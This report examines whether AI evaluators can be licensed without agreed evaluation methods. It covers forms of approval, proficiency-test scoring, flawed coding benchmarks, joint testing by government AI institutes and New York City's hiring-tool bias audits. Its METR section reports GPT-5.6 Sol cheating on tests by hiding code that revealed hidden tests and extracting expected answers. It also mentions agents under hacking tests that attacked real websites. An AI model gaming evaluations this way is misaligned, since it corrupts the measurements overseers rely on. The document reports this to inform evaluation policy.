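# Licensing AI evaluators before there is an agreed standard for AI evaluation

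## What licensing an evaluator requires

AI evaluation means testing an AI system, or examining the practices of the company that develops it, and reporting the result. An evaluator might ask a chatbot thousands of questions, try to get it to give dangerous instructions, compare a hiring tool's scores for men and women, or read a developer's safety records. An auditor is an evaluator who checks a system or company against stated criteria and gives a conclusion that other people may rely on.

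Developers' own staff do a good deal of AI evaluation, as do government institutes, non-profit research groups, academics, start-ups and large accounting firms. A third party is an evaluator that neither built the system nor buys it. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), an interview study of the trade, cites an estimate that more than 500 UK companies sell AI assurance (the British term for evaluation and related services), about 80 of them specialists.

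Customers of these companies “can’t really tell who’s legitimate”, said Shea Brown, founder of the audit firm BABL AI, in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* Fathom is a non-profit that wants governments to approve evaluators. In IAPP's *A new association wants to professionalize the AI auditing industry*, an organiser of the association described clients who had bought software to find and reduce bias, which she discovered it did not do.

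Legislators and the public worry instead about which evaluators to believe. In 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked real business and government websites, and the heads of leading AI companies then promised to let outside auditors evaluate their models. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), nearly 30 countries have backed a statement calling for independent evaluations. If governments and companies are going to rely on evaluators this much, somebody has to decide which ones are credible.

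In older trades, a licence often means that clients do not have to judge a practitioner's competence themselves. Patients do not examine their dentist's technique, because a licensing board has already done so. The board could do this only because dentists broadly agree on what good dentistry looks like, and there is no such agreement for much of AI evaluation.

### Five forms of approval

A licence is one of several kinds of official or semi-official approval, and people often confuse them.

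| Form | What the holder has shown | May others do the work without it? | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Normally competence, in a test before starting work | No | A dentist's licence to practise |
| Registration | Name, address and whatever else the register asks for; often nothing about competence | No, if the law makes registration compulsory | A firm's entry in the companies register |
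| Designation | That it meets published requirements | Yes | A hospital with official trauma-centre status; other hospitals still treat injuries |
| Certification | That a person, process, product or organisation meets a standard | Usually | The organic label on a carton of milk |
| Accreditation | That an organisation is competent to test, inspect or certify | Usually | A medical laboratory with accreditation from the UK Accreditation Service |

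Accreditors check certifiers, who in turn check products. In AI, accreditation is often missing. Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, a law firm's summary of UK government policy, notes that the existing certifications for AI assurance lack accreditation from the national body.

A buyer who sees “registered AI auditor” on a website may well assume that someone has examined the auditor, when the auditor has only filled in a form.

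### The chain behind a licence

Before a laboratory can be licensed to test toasters, someone has to set a requirement for the toaster, such as a limit on the current its casing may carry. Testing this requires a method that prescribes how to connect the toaster and where to measure. Someone also needs a way to tell whether this particular laboratory applies the method well, such as a proficiency test, which sends the same toaster to several laboratories and compares their readings with a reference value. Finally, some body has to run that comparison and have the power to refuse approval to laboratories that do badly.

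Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom about a client in the car industry that feared an AI system would distract drivers. The requirement is easy to state, but no existing benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) covered it, so her company had to devise a test. If a rival devised a different test for the same system and reached the opposite conclusion, a licensing examiner would have no reference value against which to judge either result. The examiner could check both companies' record-keeping and their staff's qualifications, but could not determine which company was better at measuring driver distraction.

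Without an agreed evaluation method, a licensing body can't check evaluators' competence, however well funded it is, and ends up examining paperwork. Even a firm pass mark is hard to set. In *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) asked whether a system should pass at 50%, 80% or 81%, and against which expectation of harm.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on audits of whole AI systems, finds that over half of the documents name no explicit auditor role and that the criteria vary widely. It compares this with aviation, where third-party auditors under US federal certification must complete training in a named quality standard. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of the field, points out that without shared standards, even a company's claim to have been audited is difficult to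 verify.

An agreed method makes it possible to notice when evaluators are bad, though it does not make them good. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of audit systems across industries, cites a study in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time on how to apply the health code. Researchers could calculate that figure because the inspectors shared a code. A randomised trial then showed that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and more consistent.

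The gap is wider for some systems than for others. For older systems that make predictions, such as credit or hiring scores, people interviewed by Groves and colleagues considered many tests reasonably well established. Generative systems are harder to test, partly because the same prompt can produce different answers. Agents, which carry out long sequences of actions on their own, are harder still. Brown writes in the Fathom essay that an outside auditor can often only attack the agent to see what breaks, or test small components and infer from them that the whole is probably safe.

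### Why agreement is slow to arrive

A licence requires an agreed method of evaluation. Someone could write down the missing methods, but people come to agree on a method by trying it and comparing results. This makes the problem circular, because evaluators need access to AI systems and paying clients to get that practice, and both tend to go to evaluators who already have some kind of credential.

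The dependence on practice is clearest in face recognition. For years the US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial face recognition systems without measuring differences between demographic groups. No committee had come up with a measure of these differences before an outside audit, *Gender Shades*, drew attention to them in 2018. Raji and colleagues recount that the institute's later testing found Asian and African American people up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white men, and that the audit also informed an industry standard.

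Access is the main obstacle for most evaluators. Developers decide who may test their models and how deeply, and testers who probe too hard risk losing access or receiving legal threats. Running the tests also takes computing power and money. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. In one 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers built new test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the testing, and the published record does not show Kenya running any of the models. Adan and colleagues note that this does not settle whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone. But in the twelve African projects, evaluators who designed the test without controlling the resources to run it had at most partial independence.

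Paying work is also hard to get. Fathom reports that a very large company that needs an AI evaluation calls one of a handful of recognised names. A new firm has too few past engagements to show what it can do, so it struggles to win more.

Evaluators can partly avoid this circle, because access today depends mostly on reputation, which people can earn without anybody's permission. *Gender Shades* was the work of researchers who held no auditor's licence. Journalists and academics have exposed other faulty systems using only what the public could see. This approach works less well for tests that need access to a model's internal workings or to an unreleased version, and those are the tests that matter for the most capable systems. The circle therefore slows the development of evaluation methods and leaves it to a small group, but does not prevent it.

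### Licensing too early, and too late

Suppose a government licensed AI evaluators next year anyway, on whatever methods were to hand. Critics expect four kinds of damage.

The most obvious risk is false assurance, where a licensed evaluator passes a system on a weak test and people take the pass as proof of safety. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash. They had government certification, but they were paid by the banks whose loan packages they rated, and a bank that disliked a rating could go to a more lenient competitor. The public may also read too much into an AI certificate. In a UK survey that Groves and colleagues cite, 53 percent of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools need certification before they reach the market.

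A licence could also entrench a weak method, because AI changes faster than anyone can write and validate an examination. One practitioner in the same interviews estimated that the practices for evaluating agents were “80% non-overlapping” with those for earlier generative models. Passing an examination on chatbots would therefore show little about a person's ability to evaluate agents. Raji and colleagues also found, in research on accounting standards, that very detailed rules can encourage box-ticking.

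A licence would also shut out some newcomers. There is substantial evidence that licensing reduces the supply of a service, but much patchier evidence that it improves quality. Raji and colleagues cite several studies in which changes to accountants' licensing requirements had no meaningful effect on quality, and one in which stricter dental licensing did not improve patients' outcomes. In AI, the excluded firms might be the ones with the better tests. The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit raises this concern in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023).

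The remaining concern is capture, where the companies under audit come to steer the auditors or the rules. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they want developers “to let us back in”. Evaluators already depend on developers without licensing, so this is a weaker objection to licensing than it looks, but a licence would add the state's endorsement. Many of the practitioners in *Going pro?* suggested their own organisation to certify the others, which suggests that organisations with a stake in the outcome would seek to write the licensing examination. But the paper also concludes that without a trusted public body the field risks capture by private interests.

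Delaying licensing also has risks, because anyone can call themselves an AI auditor in the meantime. The British Standards Institution warned in City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world’s first global standard* of a “wild west” of unchecked providers. The institution sells certification, so it has an interest in giving this warning, but the disappointed buyers of bias software suggest the concern is justified. Private organisations already sell certificates to AI auditors, and Faveri and colleagues expect them to compete by making the training cheaper and quicker. If a government waits until the science settles, a low standard may already be established in the market.

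### Accreditation, and approval of conduct

Proposals to approve AI auditors are several years old. The best known, by Raji and colleagues, recommended training, standards and accreditation through a professional organisation rather than licensing. They chose accreditation because they found some form of it in every third-party system they surveyed where the audited company picks and pays its auditor. They thought licensing would restrict supply just as demand was rising. They also thought government inspectors lacked the numbers and expertise to do the whole job, and that a regulator could still supervise under accreditation.

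NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, quoted that conclusion in its AI accountability report of March 2024. It wanted more certification of auditors but warned that strict credential requirements could reduce the number of auditors, and suggested that openness about methods might be the most important check on quality. In the report's chapter *Required Evaluations*, NTIA supported compulsory independent evaluations where the risk warrants them, while acknowledging the objection that standards were scarce.

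Accreditation is less restrictive than a licence because evaluators can work without it, but it too requires an agreed method. An accreditor has to check that a laboratory can apply a method competently, and the interviewees in *Going pro?* could not agree on what that method was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a more elaborate version, with tiers of certification, separate endorsements for fields such as biosecurity, and requirements that rise over time. This would adapt better to change, but even the lowest tier needs an examination with right and wrong answers.

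The main reply to the sceptics is that a licence could test an evaluator's conduct first and leave its skill at measurement for later. An examiner can check whether an evaluator owns shares in the company it audits, whether it sells that company other services, whether its published conclusions match its own notes, and whether it keeps those notes long enough for somebody else to check them. None of this requires agreement on how to measure an AI system. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* makes a similar case, tracing an audit's credibility to ethical standards, independence and a method that others can see and challenge. BABL AI is an audit firm and would benefit, but lawmakers in California have taken the same approach. The state's new registration law sets independence rules and a ten-year retention period for audit records without examining anyone's competence, according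 to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

There is decent evidence that conduct rules do some good. In a two-year randomised trial that Raji and colleagues cite, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool rather than by the firm they audited. But those auditors already knew how to measure pollution. An independent, honest evaluator with a poor test will still report an unreliable result, and a buyer who sees "licensed" may assume that the test was good. Licensing evaluators for their conduct therefore helps most against capture and impostors, but it could make false assurance worse unless the licence states plainly what its holder has and has not shown.

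Requiring evaluators to file what they tested, how they tested it and what they found might also help people develop a standard. Raji and colleagues proposed a register of audit reports, open to the public or to vetted readers, partly to give standards writers evidence. With these reports, others could compare two evaluations of the same system and investigate why the results differ.

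## Why evaluators' competence cannot yet be tested: METR's three scores for one model

In a proficiency test like the one for toasters, the organiser uses a simple formula to score each laboratory:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value, and σ is the spread the organiser allows among competent laboratories. Suppose a toaster's casing carries a current of 0.50 milliamps and the organiser sets σ at 0.05. A laboratory reporting 0.58 gets a z of 1.6, and one reporting 0.66 gets 3.2. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet from a European network for chemical measurement, gives the conventional reading under ISO 13528:2022. Ignoring the sign, a score of up to 2 is acceptable, so the first laboratory passes. A score of 3 or more is unacceptable, so the second fails. Anything in between is a warning.

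Most of the work in calculating the score is finding X and σ. The organiser can fix X in advance, independently of the participants, or derive it from their results. ISO's standard (2022) lists several options for σ, including expert opinion, earlier rounds of the same test and earlier studies of the method's precision. If the organiser's uncertainty about X exceeds 0.3σ, Eurachem recommends a modified score, z′, which includes that uncertainty in the denominator so that laboratories don't fail because of it.

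### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit research group that measures what AI models can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a person two hours, however quickly the model itself works. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the current test set has 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person an estimated eight hours or more.

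METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as set. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count the runs with cheating, and the model's score depended heavily on that decision.

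| How METR counts runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Each confidence interval covers only the uncertainty that remains after METR has picked a rule, not the uncertainty about which rule to pick. The 11.3-hour and 71-hour estimates each lie outside the other's interval.

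It is hard to say which rule is right. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the work as set. But the model might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating, so 11.3 hours could be too low. Counting cheating as success rewards the model for finding loopholes, which is a real skill but not the one METR wanted to measure. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval stretches to more than a year of round-the-clock work.

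The choice also affects how the model ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a score of 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, from the rival developer Anthropic. A score of 270 hours would put it far ahead.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not allow fully automated AI research. It based this judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The judgement may well be sound, and a second evaluator could agree with it while reporting a completely different time horizon. But an examiner would have no agreed correct answer to grade it against.

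### The same scores in a proficiency test

Suppose two evaluators test GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks with equal care. One counts cheating as failure and reports 11.3 hours, while the other counts it as success and reports 270 hours. An organiser wants to give each evaluator a z-score.

Time horizons differ by multiples, so the gap is best measured in doublings. From 11.3 to 270 hours is log₂(270 / 11.3), or about 4.6 doublings, and the true gap is larger because METR gave 270 only as a lower bound. An organiser who set σ at one doubling would seem generous, since an evaluator could be out by a factor of four and still pass. Yet if the reference value were 11.3 hours, an evaluator who reported 270 would get a z of 4.6 and fail. If it were 270 hours, an evaluator who reported 11.3 would get −4.6 and fail. An evaluator who discarded the cheating runs and reported 71 hours would get a warning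 against the first reference value, with a z of 2.7, and a pass against the second, with −1.9.

The σ of one doubling is an assumption for this example, and the organiser could choose a larger one. For both evaluators to pass, σ would have to be about 2.3 doublings, or roughly a factor of five. But an evaluator who reported half an hour would then also pass, even though the reference value is 11.3 hours.

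The z′ score allows for uncertainty in the reference value, but here it would pass almost everyone, whereas other settings would fail careful evaluators. Suppose the organiser compromises on 71 hours as the reference value. The interval around that value is nearly ten doublings wide, so the score's denominator becomes very large. Evaluators who reported 11.3 hours, 270 hours or even 1,000 hours would all pass.

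More fundamentally, there is no reference value. Nobody has an independent measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's true time horizon to compare with METR's, whereas an organiser can know the current in a toaster. The organiser could use the average of the participants' results, but then an evaluator would fail for using a scoring rule that few others use.

A standard could settle part of this, for example by always counting cheating as failure, as METR already does. But METR writes that the result also depends on whether the evaluator detects the cheating, and that the wording of prompts and tasks can change how often a model cheats. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. An evaluator without that access might miss some of the cheating and report a longer horizon under the same rule.

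Outsiders can't easily check the work afterwards either. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Faults in the tests themselves

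Two evaluators who agree on every setting can still both be wrong if the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used tests of programming ability, turned out to have many faults. It contains 500 problems from real open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the existing code, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works.

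OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from an older benchmark, and three experts reviewed each problem to remove bad ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 problems, or 27.6 percent of the set, that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One problem, for instance, could only be solved with a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

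Those shares apply only to the hard problems in the sample. The sample contained 82 faulty problems, about 16 percent of all 500, and OpenAI did not audit the others outside it. A model that solves 400 of the 500 problems scores 80 percent. If all 82 faulty problems were among its failures, an evaluator who noticed and removed them would report almost 96 percent. That evaluator, though more careful, would probably fail a proficiency test that used 80 percent as the reference value.

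OpenAI also found that some models had seen the answers. In its tests, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini could do this when given only a task's identification number. A high score may therefore partly reflect memory, and an evaluator can run the benchmark correctly without noticing this.

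OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later in 2026 audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Of these, AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 broken, or 27.4 percent of all the public tasks, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI put the overall share of broken tasks at about 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation. Some faults caused correct solutions to fail and others let incomplete ones pass, so an evaluator can't assume that the scores are too low.

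OpenAI conducted both audits itself, and a developer has a motive to blame a test that its models fail. The first audit covered only problems that a model had struggled with, so it was more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient. But OpenAI also reported that its own model had seen some of the answers, and it withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro when the best models were already passing 80.3 percent of the tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post by someone who audited the full set separately, estimates that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks are unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's figure, but it leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass. The two groups of reviewers that OpenAI organised also disagreed on how many tasks were broken, so the problem seems real but its exact extent is uncertain.

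### When government institutes test together

The best evidence on how much evaluators' results differ comes from a network of government AI institutes, which has run three joint testing exercises since 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

The 2024 pilot came closest to a proficiency test. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore recorded a score of 89.9 percent, the UK 94.8 and the US 96.4. The teams then shared their code and found that the scores differed because their software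 extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on how much the model could write. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions. The model scored 73.3 in the UK's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the US's. The American team spent extra time refining its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step. None of the institutes made a mistake. The British score shows what the model does with basic instructions, and the American score shows what it can do with more help.

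*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the next exercise, in which nine members tested whether two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, would refuse harmful requests in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran all the tests, and Australia and Japan repeated some of them with slightly different computing set-ups. People then graded the answers. Most languages had only a few graders, who sometimes gave a different grade when they saw the same prompt again, so part of the variation came from the graders themselves.

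In 2025 the network moved on to testing agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of work by the same nine members. Singapore led tests of whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information, with 156 tasks in each language. People and AI models graded the results. One AI judge disagreed with the human graders in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 percent. The human grades were an imperfect standard too, because the graders disagreed with each other about, for example, whether an agent acts safely when it sends a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

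The UK led the other strand, which tested two models on hacking puzzles while varying the settings. This time most of the changes made little difference. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text the agent could process brought almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's success rate. Seah and colleagues name Model E in their analysis and Model F in their summary, so it isn't clear which model was affected.

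This result counts somewhat against the idea that small choices always have a large effect on evaluators' scores. But the exercise covered only two models, and the margins of error were wide. It also found more faulty tests. On the benchmark the team checked, a keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. One puzzle's instructions called a file `encrypt.txt` instead of `encrypt.py`, and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search can produce false alarms, and a better model might have worked around some of the faults. But an evaluator who never read the transcripts would have attributed all these failures to the model.

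None of the exercises graded the institutes, and after the pilot they mostly divided up the work instead of all measuring the same thing.

### Tasks that are standard enough to check

The GSM8K results suggest that evaluators' competence can be tested, at least for simple tasks. A proficiency test that used the American score of 96.4 as the reference value and a σ of two percentage points would have caught the error in Singapore's first score, which gets a z of about −3.3 and fails. Singapore's corrected score gets −0.1 and the British score gets −0.8, so both pass.

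This works because the task leaves little room for judgement. Every evaluator can download the same model, the questions have known answers, and an organiser can fix the instructions, the settings and the software that reads the answers. Other benchmarks with multiple-choice questions or short factual answers would work, as would SQuAD2.0 if everyone used the same prompt. Some longer written answers might also be suitable if the organiser first checked the automatic grading against human graders.

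The institutes have started to write down good practice. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide for third-party evaluators who run existing, automatically graded tests. It tells them to define in advance what they want to measure, check whether a benchmark is too easy or too hard, use the same scoring criteria for every model and document each change they make, all of which an examiner could already check.

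The guide doesn't cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. It also leaves out how to design a new test and how to interpret the results. For frontier models, these are the harder and more important parts of evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will work on further guidance, especially for agents.

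Even for simple benchmarks, the guide does not always require identical prompts. Evaluators comparing how models respond to the same prompt should keep it fixed, but evaluators trying to find the most a model can do may need to adapt the prompt to each model. An organiser would have to specify which purpose the test had before it could mark any evaluator wrong.

The easiest tasks to check are among the least informative. The pilot's organisers acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably saturated, meaning that the best models all now score too highly to be distinguished by their results. An evaluator that gets GSM8K right has shown that it can run software carefully and read the output, and a customer might reasonably avoid one that failed. But success on GSM8K is little evidence that the evaluator would notice an agent cheating on a task that takes a person eight hours.

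An organiser could test that skill more directly by establishing which runs in a batch of transcripts contain cheating, giving the batch to evaluators, and counting how many of those runs each evaluator finds and how many honest runs it wrongly flags. The graders in the 2025 exercise sometimes disagreed about the same transcript, so the organiser would have to use only clear cases. This would create a real reference value for one part of METR's work, but the organiser would still have to decide whether a run with cheating counts as a failure.

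## New York City: a measure fixed by law, with no licence for auditors

New York City dealt with the lack of an agreed method by writing one into its rules. Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The rules prescribe the main calculation, and auditors need no licence, registration or other approval to carry it out.

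The city passed the law in December 2021. When it took effect in January 2023, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, was still writing the detailed rules. DCWP published the final rules in April 2023, after two drafts, and began enforcement on 5 July. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes New York as the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

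The law covers jobs done at least partly from an office in the city, and fully remote jobs attached to one. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official list of questions and answers, the law applies to screening as well as final decisions, so a tool that only sorts CVs before interviews needs an audit too. Software that searches for people who haven't applied does not need one. The employer or employment agency, not the vendor that built the tool, must make sure that the audit happens, publish a summary of the results and warn applicants who live in the city that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

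The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight can therefore use the same software without an audit.

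The final rule defines an independent auditor as a person or group capable of “objective and impartial judgment” on the audit. It excludes anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The definition requires no particular skill, so someone with no training in statistics could qualify. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors, and nobody has to check an auditor's independence before the work starts. The vendor may arrange the audit.

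### The impact ratio

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who move forward, and the auditor turns this into an impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 60 of the men and 30 of the women for an interview. The men's selection rate is 60/200 = 0.30 and the women's is 30/150 = 0.20, so the women's impact ratio is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. The men, as the most selected group, have a ratio of 1. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

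Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to act on a low one. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring process disadvantages a group. The women's 0.67 is below that threshold, but Local Law 144 allows the employer to publish it and keep using the tool. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply. One of the sample audits in DCWP's rules includes a ratio of 0.33, for Asian women whom a tool had scored on “culture fit”.

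That sample also shows how much one person's score can change the ratio for a small group. It includes four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom scored above the median, giving the group a ratio of 1. If one of the three had scored below the median, the ratio would have dropped to 0.67. DCWP has set no specific requirement for statistical significance.

Many tools only score applicants and leave the selection to the employer. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants, and compares the shares. This can hide large differences in who is selected. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16 percent for men and 4 percent for women, a ratio of 0.25. Gerchick,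 Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call the median unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs.

An impact ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that picked candidates at random would select each group at about the same rate and get ratios close to 1. None of the calculations that DCWP requires measures how well the tool predicts job performance, covers age or disability, or compares the tool with a human recruiter, who might be more or less biased.

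### What the auditors produced

Anyone with a table of applicants can calculate an impact ratio. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software from their auditing firm, Eticas, that automates the required tests. The harder decisions come before and after the calculation, and the city leaves most of them to the auditor. These decisions include how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*).

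For *Auditing Work*, a study of this law, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. The study found wide disagreement over who was a legitimate auditor, and identified four roles that auditors played, each with its own services. Auditors also had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. At least nine interviewees brought up the four-fifths rule, which the law never mentions, as a flawed target that they had to address because their clients cared about it. The sample is small, and some firms that had published audits declined to take part.

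The audits themselves are better evidence of quality. Gerchick and colleagues gathered all they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, wrote more than half of the reports.

Auditors also calculated impact ratios inconsistently. The city's formula divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so no ratio can exceed 1. Yet 54 percent of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, usually because auditors differed on which groups could count as the most selected. An auditor might, for instance, ignore a very small group when identifying the most selected group but still report the small group's ratio. Some reports also gave selection rates that did not match the numbers of applicants in the same table.

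The data caused more serious problems. Auditors are supposed to use records of the tool's past decisions, but they may use test data if there are too few records, and 16 percent of the reports did. DCWP has set no requirements for test data, in order to "allow for flexibility and development of best practices". Some auditors produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. If the auditor draws every score from the same random distribution, the groups will come out nearly equal, whatever the real tool does. A reader can't tell from a published ratio of 0.95 alone whether it came from thousands of real decisions or from invented ones.

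Employers may also rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report.

In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, which could change the results. Suppose that in the earlier example another 50 people had applied without giving their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 30/200, or 0.15, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.5. If the tool selected them, the rate would be 80/200, or 0.40, and women would be the favoured group. Gerchick and colleagues calculated this range wherever an audit gave enough information, and found that 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure assumes an extreme case, because the missing applicants are unlikely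 to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28 percent.

For applicants missing from the calculations, the rules require the audit only to state their number. Some auditors still drew firm conclusions. One declared that tools had “passed” its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. Another audit, based entirely on test data, came with a colour-coded dashboard with every result in green. Critics of early licensing fear this kind of false assurance, but in New York it arose without any licence for auditors.

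### Employers who decided that the law did not apply

Most employers posted neither an audit report nor a notice to applicants. In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that had jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

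An outsider can't tell how many of the roughly 95 percent of these employers without a report broke the law. An employer without one may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity “null compliance”. Of the 26 employers that replied to the team's emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The employers in the sample were mostly ones that recruit Cornell University students, so the figures might be different for, say, warehouse or shop jobs.

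Groves and colleagues found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered their tools exempt. Employers also had a financial reason to treat their tools as exempt. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day) and notes that discrimination cases can cost much more. A published ratio below 0.8 could be used as evidence in such a case.

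The published results probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Auditors told the interviewers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

Nearly all of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were above 0.8, whereas Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of audits. The results differ partly because the first figure counts ratios and the second counts audits. Reports in Wright and colleagues' study contained about 30 ratios on average, and one low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53 percent.

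### Weak enforcement, and changes in 2026

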